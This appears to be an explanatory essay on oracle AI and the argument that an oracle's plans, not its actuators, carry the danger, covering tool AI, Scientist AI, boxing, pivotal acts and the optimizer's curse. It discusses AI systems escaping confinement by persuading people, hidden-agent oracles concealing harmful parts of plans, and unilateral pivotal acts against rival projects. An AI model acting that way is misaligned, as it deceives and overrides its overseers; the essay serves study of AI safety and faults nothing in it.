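# The danger in an oracle's plans rather than in its actuators

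## What an oracle is, and why it is asked to stop rival AI projects

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It has no robot arm, bank account or open network connection, and people decide for themselves what to do with its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early debate took place. The idea appeals because people could draw on an intelligence far above their own without letting it run anything.

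One argument against oracles is that their answers can be dangerous even if the system never does anything except answer. If an answer is a plan strong enough to stop every rival AI project, the people who follow it may cause consequences they cannot foresee. To understand why anyone would want such a plan, one needs to know the history of the idea and what its supporters feared other developers would build.

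### Oracles, tools and agents

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about outcomes. An actuator is any means by which a system acts directly on the world, such as a robot arm, a bank account, or a network connection. A plan is an answer that sets out what to do to reach a stated goal.

A route planner that shows its results on a screen works as an oracle. A driver enters a destination, and the software scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. That route is its plan, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or take the train. If the same software is installed in a driverless car, it finds the same route by the same method, but then it also turns the wheel and applies the brakes. The system is now an agent, and the steering and brakes are its actuators.

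Holden Karnofsky used the first half of this example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012 to introduce tool AI. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user A, the intermediate outcomes that A would probably cause, and the other actions that scored well. Tool AI is therefore a proposal to build an oracle as a program that ranks options and has no goal of its own that the ranking serves.

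The line between an oracle and an agent is less sharp than the example suggests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals and how wide its "affordances" are, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. An oracle has a few, because people read its answers and some will act on them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) likewise notes that even a perfectly sealed system can affect the world through its answers.

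### The idea that an AI which only answers is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2008 he had often heard people propose building an AI that only answers questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he gave their usual reasoning, that such an AI would need no goals, so nobody would have to work out how to give it good ones.

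Yudkowsky replied that answering well is a demanding task. The system must decide what information to gather, distil it, and pick one response out of an immense number of possible ones. He thought this required a goal of answering questions and a powerful search for ways to achieve it. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything, but they had to buy the watch, learn to turn their head and mean to reply. He thought an oracle was possible, but that its builders would run into most of the difficulties of building a trustworthy agent, only later and in a less obvious place. He also disliked the idea of people wielding powers that no human could have invented. In the discussion beneath the essay, he wrote that because Bostrom took the concept seriously, he reconsidered it every year or so and asked how much safety it would provide.

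Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg gave the idea its first long treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They observed that making a superintelligent system with possibly flawed goals safe had turned out to be considerably harder than expected, and an oracle looked like a narrower problem. They found that it too presented considerable challenges, and examined the methods of control one by one, including physical isolation ("boxing"), choosing questions that are safe to ask, and defences against a system that manipulates the people it talks to. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites them for the view that isolation guarantees little if the system is misaligned with its users, meaning that it works towards something they do not want.

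Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI the same year, while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The oracle of the 2012 paper seemed to him to be an agent in a box, with a drive of its own that its keepers had to contain. Google Maps has no such drive and gains nothing from tricking its user, and he saw no reason why a vastly more capable program with the same structure should be different. He argued that practically all software either worked as a tool or easily could, so people should expect the same of advanced AI by default.

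Yudkowsky replied a little later that a planning oracle and an agent would look far more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model of the world, some representation of what the user wants, and a way to find good plans without trying every possible one. The oracle also needs a way to make the result clear to a person. Karnofsky's sketch named these components but didn't explain how any of them would work. Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky was wrong about how often software consults people before acting. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking anyone, factory robots do not wait for approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how often this happens because they mostly see the software that does consult them.

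Armstrong mostly sided with Yudkowsky. In *Tools versus agents* he judged a tool AI safer than an agent, "but not by much". He agreed that tools work very well for getting someone from one town to the next, but expected an agent to be much more useful when a plan involves research and experiments.

Later events partly support both men. The chatbots of the early 2020s did little besides answer questions, roughly as Karnofsky had predicted. Their developers then connected the same models to browsers, code and payment systems, because customers would rather have a task done than read instructions.

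### Scientist AI

The most prominent recent proposal for an oracle is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts carry explicit uncertainty. The world model keeps many theories in play, each weighted by how probable the data make it, and the inference machine returns a probability for each answer. In the usual notation of Bayesian statistics, which the design follows,

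P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. If two theories of a disease fit the evidence equally well and disagree about whether a drug will work, the answer should come out somewhere in the middle. Bengio and colleagues name three uses. Scientists could use the system to speed up their research. Developers could use it as a guardrail, which estimates the harm that an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. And AI researchers could use it to help them build still more capable systems more safely than they could with agents.

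Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the Scientist AI from developing unintended agency. They would train it on an objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, so that it cannot improve its score by changing anything. They would also ask it about a hypothetical world in which it does not exist or has no influence, because a forecast of an election result could otherwise sway voters and make itself true. They also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, which the system would approximate more closely with more computing power. If so, the system would become safer as it grew, whereas they expect agents to become less safe.

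Some readers doubt that the design is as far from an agent as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims. Beneath a LessWrong summary of the paper, one commenter pointed out that a program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the move it grades highest. Another replied that how a system is trained matters more than whether it is called an agent, and that a system that learns from the long-run results of its actions in the world is likely to become a dangerous agent, while one that learns only from the quality of its outputs is much less likely to. The reply seems right about where goals come from, but it does not answer the chess example, in which the program has no goals and a person turns its grades into moves.

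Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking what to do to reach some goal, then feeding it the observations that follow each step. They class this as misuse by bad actors and look to guardrails, security and law to prevent it, but a well-meaning user would follow the same procedure.

### Why one safe system is not enough

If a careful developer builds an oracle that only answers questions, other developers can still build agents. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that an AI that only gives advice keeps slow humans in the loop, so robots from someone with a different strategy would soon overrun its owners.

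Karnofsky called this objection the "race for power". He answered that a programmer reckless enough to launch an agent would also ignore any theory of safe goals, and that the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair point against the Singularity Institute, whose work was developing such a theory, but it leaves open who would impose these measures on every laboratory in every country, and how.

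Developers face strong pressures. Bengio and colleagues list profit (they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars), military competition between states, and the human tendency to believe what suits one's interests. They see global coordination as the only way out, and hope that governments would be readier to agree if there were a safe route to most of the benefits. Their guardrail helps only where an agent's owner chooses to install it or a law requires it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is gloomier. It supposes that developers have learned to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most tasks) follow orders, and that nobody then stops more of it from appearing. AGI would spread, and its owners would face each other in a one-time prisoner's dilemma in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

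As of October 2026, the leading developers sell agents that write and run software and operate computers for their customers. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, works on non-agentic AI instead. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning meeting, Bengio proposed using non-agentic systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs to, or outputs from, agents that people have no reason to trust.

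### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of rivals is the pivotal act, an act strong enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He set out the reasoning in September 2021 in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about the prospects. MIRI later published the conversation.

Yudkowsky supposed that AGI becomes possible at some point, and that developers can then scale it up to a dangerous level. In the best case, only a very few actors have it for between three months and two years, and they have the sense not to scale it up. After that, too many others have the code, and one of them will scale it up. While only those few have AGI, he said, "somebody has to perform some feat that causes the world to not be destroyed". The feat must "flip the gameboard" and not merely delay the next move. He knew of no sufficient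 feat that people could perform without AGI, since otherwise they could do it now. So the first owners of AGI would have to use it to perform the feat, and they should pick the least dangerous use that is still powerful enough.

His stock example is to build self-replicating nanosystems that spread through the open air and melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not propose doing this, because far too many details would have to go right, and he said he had a different act in mind, which he did not name. The example illustrates how powerful the act has to be and how far it would be from anything politicians now discuss.

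Ngo wondered whether a system could help by solving intellectual problems, which seemed less dangerous to him than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI brings about outcomes in the world. He made a partial exception for mathematics. If an AI that only proved theorems could make a pivotal act possible, without having to explain the theorems to people, he would prioritize that research over everything else. But he knew of no theorem that would make such an act possible.

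An oracle has no actuators, so it cannot melt a GPU itself. If its owners accept Yudkowsky's reasoning, the most direct way for it to help is to tell them how to perform the act, so they ask it for a plan. The plan will be one they could not have devised themselves, because otherwise they would not have needed the oracle.

Several researchers reject the framing. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch criticised the idea that one team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, even by nonviolent means. He found the arguments for it flawed and thought that the intention harms the institutions that adopt it. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends spreading the change over many acts by many people and institutions. He admitted that this would take more effort to coordinate, but nobody would have to take such an extreme risk. Eight members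 of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, recorded their own views, not the company's, in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. One of them wrote in the discussion that most of the group thought it unlikely that a single act by a small group would be necessary, and also objected to the framing on normative grounds.

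If Critch is right, an oracle could still help with many of the smaller steps, and no single answer would have to be enough to stop every rival.

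## The argument that the plan itself is the danger

Suppose Yudkowsky is right that stopping every rival takes one very powerful act. The owners of an oracle ask it for a plan to carry out such an act, read the plan, and follow it. The argument that this is dangerous has five premises.

1. Only a very strong act will stop every rival AI project.
2. People know of no such act that they could carry out unaided.
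3. So a useful answer must contain something that people could not have devised.
4. People cannot foresee everything that following the answer will cause.
5. Nothing guarantees that the unforeseen part is harmless.

The conclusion is that following the answer is hazardous, whether or not the oracle has any actuators.

Yudkowsky has made all of these points, in different places and in reply to different people. The first two come from his conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, and the conclusion comes from emails he wrote that November. His fullest defence of the fourth is in his long 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, which the DeepMind team answered. When the conversation with Ngo came out, he asked readers not to describe any one argument as his "main" one, because he fits his answers to whatever the other person doubts. The five premises are a reconstruction, and he might divide the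 argument differently.

### Plans that the AI does not execute

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new work for others in the field. On 6 November 2021 he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their conversation and asked them to check it. MIRI published the emails and a later discussion as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*.

One of Ngo's suggestions in Shah's draft was to build an oracle, a general AI system that states plans for a goal people specify without executing them. As Shah understood Yudkowsky's response, this might be an improvement, but not a big one, because it is "the plan itself that is risky". A plan made for a goal other than the one people meant could still cause extinction if people did not understand the plan. Shah traced the danger to "misaligned optimization", meaning a search for whatever scores best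 on a measure that differs from what people want. He added that this would be dangerous even if no "agent" specifically wanted the goal.

Yudkowsky replied the same day and rejected the faint praise. He wrote that taking execution away was "not a significant improvement" if people are supposed to use the plans to do something powerful enough to save the world. He also thought the remark that there was no agent was confused, and said he would never put his own view that way. He would ask anyone stuck on the word "agent" to try to talk without it.

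Shah changed the summary for issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"*. That version keeps the sentence about the plan itself but drops the phrase about an improvement and the remark about agents. It also keeps two conditions that the five premises lack or state differently: the system made the plan for the wrong goal, and people do not understand the plan. Shah's sentence needs these conditions because its conclusion is extinction, while the five premises conclude only that there is a hazard and do not mention the oracle's goal.

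Shah accepted only part of the argument he was summarising. He agreed emphatically that high-impact plans require the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky fears, which involves forecasting consequences, looking for obstacles and finding ways around them. But he wrote that if a system only states its plans, they can cause extinction only when they are so complicated that the people carrying them out don't realise where they are heading. An oracle would therefore have to be more intelligent than an agent to be equally dangerous. Shah thought it "non-trivially probable" that limiting systems to stating plans, along with similar measures, would be enough up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act requires. The two men disagree about whether improving AI systems will produce plans strong enough for a pivotal act before they produce plans too complicated for the people following them to understand.

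### As useful as a rock

Yudkowsky allowed that plans could be safe if they were so weak that nothing inhumanly big happened when people carried them out. But he wrote that this would make the AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that its owners would be in the same position towards their rivals as if they had a rock instead. Like a rock, the oracle would neither harm nor stop anyone. In 2022 he made the same point using a sponge as the comparison.

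A plan strong enough to stop every rival could do damage on the same scale if it contained a mistake, but a plan too weak to do such damage would not let the owners stop their rivals. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky argued that optimists avoid this dilemma by speaking vaguely of "an AGI that just helps humans", a phrase that fits very different systems. When asked how powerful it would be, they imagine it handing over complete recipes for building nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem.

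Shah suggested, for example, that an AI assistant could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. Another could search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and wanted to try them, but did not expect them to be enough. He was blunter about help with reading and summarising research, saying that if it could save the world, people should be trying to spend at least $50 million on it now, with human staff. Shah replied that spending $50 million on good assistants did not seem crazy, though he agreed that this was not the main thing to think about.

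The $50 million test works well against proposals that amount to a little extra labour, but less well against proposals for an enormous amount of ordinary help. No one can hire a hundred thousand competent researchers for a month at that price, but an AI system might one day do as much work, with each piece as readable as a colleague's. Yudkowsky would probably answer that the useful part of such work would not stay readable. In the emails he wrote that AI systems that do alignment research better than people are dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work they are doing", however narrow the method.

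The comparison with a rock also applies only to competition with rival AI developers. An oracle that helps find a malaria drug greatly benefits people with malaria, even though it does nothing to stop a reckless AI laboratory.

### Instructions that nobody can read for their purpose

Yudkowsky's placeholder for a pivotal act, self-copying nanosystems (machines built at the scale of molecules) that melt all GPUs, shows what an unreadable plan might look like. His prepared reply to anyone outraged by the example is "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." In 2022 he called the example a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He pointed out that if nothing weaker would do, melting the GPUs would be the right answer and he could not disown it.

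Suppose the owners of an oracle ask for such a machine and receive a design. Yudkowsky described the design to Shah as "megabytes of instructions going to small manipulators", which repeat them to lay trillions of atoms in place. A reader can understand any single instruction, since it may only move one atom to one position. With patience and software, readers could also confirm that the file is complete and that the manipulators will obey it. They would still not know what the finished machine does, including how it tells a GPU from the electronics in a hospital scanner, what makes it stop copying itself, what a faulty copy does, and whether it has any function they did not ask for. They could not find the answers in any one line of the file, because the answers depend on how all the parts behave together in wind, rain and living tissue.

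The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* is about this size. It has about 4.6 million letters, which at two bits per letter is a little over a megabyte. Biologists have had the full sequence since 1997 and have studied the organism as closely as any on Earth, yet they still do not know what many of its genes do. They have also been able to grow it and watch it, whereas the oracle's owners would want to understand their machine before they released the first one.

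Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, retold the argument for a wider audience. In his version, the best people can do with the AI's plan is try hard to check that the schematic is for the machine they want, and he asked, "How good are you at reading nanomachine schematics?"

MIRI's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* uses examples from nature to argue that such machines are possible. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and their numbers can double in less than a day. Ribosomes, which are parts of cells, assemble whatever protein their instructions encode. These examples are good evidence that small self-copying machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone could design one that finds every GPU on Earth and then stops. The argument about plans does not depend on whether anyone could, because any plan with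 enough reach would serve as an example if people could check its steps but not its result.

The example favours Yudkowsky's side, because instructions for placing atoms are about the least readable answer an oracle could give. A strategy for negotiating a treaty would be written in ordinary sentences. The surprises would come from how governments reacted to it, and nobody can fully foresee that when a human diplomat writes the strategy either.

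### Why the reader cannot foresee the consequences

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky gave several reasons for thinking that people could not work out what a pivotal plan would do. A powerful AI considers options that people never look at, so they cannot go through all the possibilities it considered. Its output produces its final effects by acting on the real world, which is huge and only partly understood. And if people could not have made the plan, the AI must know something that they do not, at the least that these actions lead to the intended result. Without that knowledge, they cannot work out what else the actions will lead to.

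He concluded that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could safely use to save the world after checking it. He added that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that field. People could not be sure they fully understood the plans of even an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

The same list includes the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw its design could not tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they did not know. Yudkowsky was explaining how a superintelligence might get the better of human minds, but the example applies to plans too.

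The later history of cooling machines fits the argument even better. Around 1930 chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, partly because they were neither toxic nor flammable. The inventors knew exactly why the air came out cold, but they did not know that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Two chemists worked that out in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. People devised this plan themselves, understood how it worked and still missed its worst effect, so unforeseen harm does not require an oracle. They survived the mistake because the damage built up over decades and they could stop. An oracle's owners might not have decades, because Yudkowsky's pivotal act has to work before rivals catch up.

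### Which steps follow and which are bets

The argument assumes that only a very strong act will stop every rival. This assumption about technology and politics is uncertain, and Critch and most of the DeepMind group reject it. If many modest steps would be enough, the rest of the argument doesn't apply.

The second premise, that people know of no such act they could do unaided, is also empirical. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's web pages for the book include a draft treaty. If governments everywhere agreed to stop the dangerous work and enforced the agreement, they would stop every rival without an oracle's help. So people do know of an act that might suffice, but they lack a way to get governments to do it. Yudkowsky can reply that this makes no difference to the owners of an oracle, who still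 cannot bring about the result by themselves. But knowing of such an act does change what the owners might ask for, since a plan to win support for a treaty is very different from a design for a self-copying machine.

The third premise, that a useful answer must contain something people could not have devised, nearly follows from the first two. It does not follow completely, because people who don't know of an act might still devise one if they kept looking. Yudkowsky supports the premise by saying that people have already looked. The argument only requires that they could not devise the act before a rival builds something dangerous.

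People can sometimes foresee the consequences of a plan they could not have devised. A bank manager who has forgotten the combination of a safe may be unable to guess it, but she knows that the right number will open the safe. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promised to hand over a trustworthy superintelligence as soon as they received a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. The proof might be too hard for any living mathematician to find, but a computer could check it line by line, and everyone would know what it was for. He thought this would be a plausible but not certain way to save the world. The fourth premise therefore assumes that real pivotal acts are not like the proof, and whether people can check an oracle's plans depends on whether that assumption is right.

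The fifth premise looks almost too weak to dispute, since nothing guarantees that a new medicine is harmless either. Drug companies test the medicine on a few volunteers first. Yudkowsky argued to Shah that nothing similar would work here, because nobody can ask an AI for a billion nanosystems, label the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, and train it on the labels. The first lethal one would kill everyone who could label it. This argument is strong for acts that work only at full scale, but weaker for plans that people can carry out in stages, with a chance to stop after each.

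Rejecting an oracle's flawed plans and asking for new ones gives less protection than it seems to. MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* considers developers who ask an AI how to solve the alignment problem, reject every proposal in which they find a flaw, and keep asking. Eventually they get a proposal that may still be full of flaws but is too complicated for them to find any. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 proposal in 100 is sound and that reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 sound ones and 99 bad ones pass, so a proposal that passes has about a 9% chance of being sound. If the proposals become so complicated that reviewers catch only half of the bad ones, the chance falls to about 2%. Review improves the odds in both cases, but even a 9% chance is too low to justify building a superintelligence.

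The conclusion follows from the five premises if "hazardous" means that people cannot rule out serious harm. None of the premises depends on who carries out the plan, so the conclusion holds whether people or machines do it. The first premise also implies that the possible harm is large, because an act that affects every AI laboratory in the world will probably affect everyone else too.

Yudkowsky believes something much stronger, that everyone will probably die. This conclusion requires the further premise that a search for plans of great effect tends to find harmful ones, not merely that it might. The central claim of the 2025 book, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Jakub Kraus was not convinced. His December 2025 review of the book for Lawfare, a website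 on law and national security, is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### Other dangers that are easy to confuse with this one

The danger in an oracle's plans is most often confused with the danger of a hidden agent, an oracle that uses its answers to pursue its own goals. The two call for different remedies. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 3* argues that an AI able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to "want" things, meaning that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, whether or not it feels anything. Such an oracle would have a motive to hide the harmful part of a plan, but the five premises do not require a motive. The reader of the nanosystem file could not tell what the machine does even if someone proved that the oracle wanted nothing. In the conversation that Alexander retells, Yudkowsky urged Ngo to see that the danger lay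 in "the structure of planning" and not in whether the planner cared about the real world.

Misuse is a problem with the person who asks. In the emails, Shah attributed to Ngo the idea that narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo replied that he did not endorse this, since plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world. Strict control over who may ask questions would help against those people, but it would not protect a careful and decent questioner who gets the result she asked for along with one she did not.

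Most writing on boxing is concerned with escape. A system that can send text to people might persuade one of them to let it out or to run some code for it. Alexander treats the danger of the plan as a separate problem. The owners can make confinement irrelevant without any escape, by taking the AI's design to the factory themselves. Once they are building nanomachines to that design, he writes, "it's not exactly stuck harmlessly in a box".

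People can also carry out a good plan badly. They may skip a step, misread a quantity or buy a cheaper part, and better training and supervision would reduce these mistakes. When the plan itself is at fault, careful work does not help, because the harm comes from doing exactly what the plan prescribes. Refrigerator makers in the 1950s followed their designs competently, and the refrigerant still damaged the ozone layer. The line between the two kinds of failure can be hard to draw. If one ordinary slip by a tired technician turns a plan into a disaster, the plan is partly at fault, because people were always going to carry it out.

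## How a harmful plan can come from a system with no goals

The five premises do not establish how likely the unforeseen part of a plan is to do harm. Yudkowsky expects an oracle's surprises to be much worse than anyone else's, even though an oracle that wants nothing has no motive to hide a trap in its answers. His reason is that the oracle selects, from a vast number of plans, the one whose expected effects score best on some measure.

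A navigation app selects in the same way. If it ranks routes only by travel time, it will send a stream of cars past a school to save two minutes, even though it has no aim of harming children. The ranking doesn't include the children's safety, so any gain in speed outweighs it.

### Choosing plans by their results

In the second of their published conversations, on 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans that people see. If engineers build a superintelligence to design nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the machine sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

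Ngo answered with the example of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. It recognises objects without choosing its outputs for their results, so perhaps a planner could output plans the same way. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path through time to some outcome, and that a system that preferred no outcome to any other would do no better than random twitching. In his view the danger comes from the work of finding a plan that reaches an outcome, whatever kind of system does it.

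Yudkowsky had earlier tried to explain this with a broken time machine that has no mind at all and emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If a design for nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips than any other output, the time machine emits that design. It has no hostility towards the programmers. Their deaths would in fact lead to more paperclips, and a strong enough search for paperclips will find outputs that cause them. He added that no superintelligence could match the time machine, which could also pick winning lottery tickets.

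Ngo doubted that everything effective is a search. When he writes a poem, he may plan only a few words ahead and consider a couple of possibilities, yet the finished poem is highly polished. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at a search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous however it works. He had earlier described how a cat can hunt well with no obvious search in its brain. Each time the cat misses a mouse, small adjustments are made all over its brain, and it later moves by looking up the adjusted patterns, which past failures have shaped to catch mice. Training can shape an AI system in the same way, so an oracle that answers instantly, with no visible search, may still output plans of a kind that training selected for their effects. The danger therefore depends largely on whether its developers rewarded plans that worked or something else, such as accurate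 predictions.

### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo then proposed a planner for hypothetical cases. People give it a goal and a situation, which need not be real, and it outputs a plan that would achieve the goal if someone carried it out in that situation. He thought this system was different from an agent that is trying to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in.

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, but it did not produce creatures that explicitly aim to do so, and a system trained on hypothetical problems might likewise end up caring about more than hypothetical problems. He also pointed out that people can give the planner the actual world as its hypothetical one. He placed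 the danger in the structure of planning because the planner would then do the same planning as a dangerous agent, with no change to its insides and without having begun to care about anything.

Suppose the owners describe an imaginary valley where a river floods the main town, and ask for the surest way to keep the town dry. The planner designs a diversion channel. If the valley is a copy of a real one and the owners dig the channel, the water goes to the same place whether or not the planner thought the valley was real. If their description left out a village downstream, the planner could not have allowed for it. Ngo's design is still useful because a planner with no stake in the actual world has no reason to deceive its owners, but it does not protect the village from a plan based on an incomplete description.

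Soares, who was moderating, objected on behalf of future readers that the hypothetical planner only describes plans that would work, whereas the frightening kind of system carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but replied that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command" away from being the frightening kind. A shell command is an instruction that a user types to start a program, and a single line can feed one program's output into another. He meant that turning the planner into an agent would take very little work. Even if nobody runs that command, owners who have asked for a plan to stop their rivals mean to follow it, so they would carry it out themselves.

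### How picking the best plan gathers flaws

A simple calculation shows what selection does to mistakes. Suppose a planner scores each candidate plan and the scores contain random errors, which follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that all the plans are equally good. The scores then differ only because of the errors, and the plan that comes top is the one with the most flattering error. With n candidates, the winner's score is too high on average by the expected value of the largest of n errors:

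E[max(ε₁, …, εₙ)] ≈ 2.5 for n = 100, and ≈ 4.9 for n = 1,000,000.

The average is 0 with a single candidate and keeps growing as the number of candidates n increases, though slowly, staying below √(2 ln n). Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it affects a committee picking the best of a hundred building tenders as much as it affects a machine.

Real plans also differ in quality. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the scoring errors. The best-scoring plan among a million then scores about 6.9 points above a typical plan and is actually about 3.4 points better. Half of its apparent advantage is real, whether there are a hundred candidates or a million. If the standard deviation of quality is three times that of the errors, 90% of the advantage is real.

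This bears on another of Ngo's suggestions, which was to train the planner so that only the broad outlines of its plans get through. His intuition was that each plan would have a part that cooperates with whoever carries it out and a part that is adversarial. Yudkowsky mocked this as hoping to keep only the good part of a potion that also has a bad part. Ngo replied that he did not think the parts were separable, but that in some cases one might be much larger than the other. If one loosely equates his adversarial part with the error in the calculation, he is right that their relative sizes can differ. A wider search increases both parts in proportion, while a more accurate score makes the good part larger relative to the bad. But a plan's parts may not add up like points, because one lethal mistake can cancel any amount of genuine quality.

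The kind of flaw matters too, because selection favors only flaws that raise a plan's score. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 contains a dangerous flaw and the plans are otherwise equally good. If the flaw doesn't affect the score, the winner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it, however many candidates there are. If the flaw adds 4 points, perhaps because the plan skips a slow safety test and so looks faster and more likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 9% with 100 candidates. With a million candidates, the winner is practically certain to contain it, since about a thousand flawed plans have that advantage.

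The highest-scoring plan therefore tends to contain unnoticed flaws that inflate its score, even if nobody put them there on purpose. These flaws need not be catastrophic. An error of 4.9 points might mean that a bridge costs twice the forecast. To expect a disaster, we need a reason to think that the features that make a plan deadly also make it score well.

### Most plans, by what measure?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) gives one reason a harmful plan can come from a system with no goals. The post is a lightly fictionalised conversation between Raemon, a LessWrong developer, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The fictional Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and "consequentialism", here meaning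 choosing actions for their results. He adds that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to people, because human values are complex and take a lot of information to specify, so few plans happen to respect them all. He thinks people would have to read vastly more than 100 of an oracle's plans to reach a good one, though they may imagine that half of those 100 would be reasonable.

The first half of this is plausible. Money, computers and influence help with nearly any large project, so ranking plans by chance of success will favour those that acquire them. But "most" is meaningless without a way to count plans. The commenter Dweomite pointed out that for every plan of the form "build a powerful planner and give it the problem", there should be a longer plan that spells out what that planner would have done, and thought the claim should be about simple plans. Another commenter, tailcalled,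 replied that a finite set of plans will not contain plans that long, and that an infinite set requires a rule for weighting plans, which will favour the simple ones anyway.

In a separate comment, tailcalled argued that the share of dangerous answers depends on what form the oracle's answer can take. If the answer must be a chemical mixture to inject into a cancer patient, a mixture containing nanobots that seize power and then research a cure is technically a solution. But it needs a huge number of coordinated parts, and mixtures that simply work are probably much more common among the possible answers. The likely bad answers are mixtures that kill both the cancer and the patient. If the answer is a program to run on a server, the program needs a good deal of power before it can treat anyone, and seizing more is then a much smaller step. Donald Hobson gave a similar example from chemistry.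 A search that simulates every arrangement of 100 atoms in a vacuum could find useful molecules, but it would not favour a drug that makes people careless about AI, because the simulation contains no people.

The more formal results depend on the same thing. Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about when seeking power is useful, described a toy agent that can change one pixel of a 100 × 100 image at each of 50 steps. One opening move locks it into a single future, while another leaves 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories open. For any ranking of the histories, if every reshuffled version counts equally, at most about one version in 10¹⁹⁶ strictly prefers the move that gives up all the options. The others are an overwhelming majority of goals when each counts once, but people don't pick their requests to an oracle at random from such a set.

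Whether a real oracle proposes a harmful plan depends on how it generates plans and how hard it selects among them. A system that learned from human writing would mostly generate plans like those people write, such as running hospital trials or applying for grants, and few would involve seizing a government. The harder the system selects for success, the further its chosen plan moves from typical ones towards whatever works best, and the stronger Raemon's claim becomes. The claim is weak for an oracle that suggests a few sensible options, and much stronger for one that must find a plan nobody else could.

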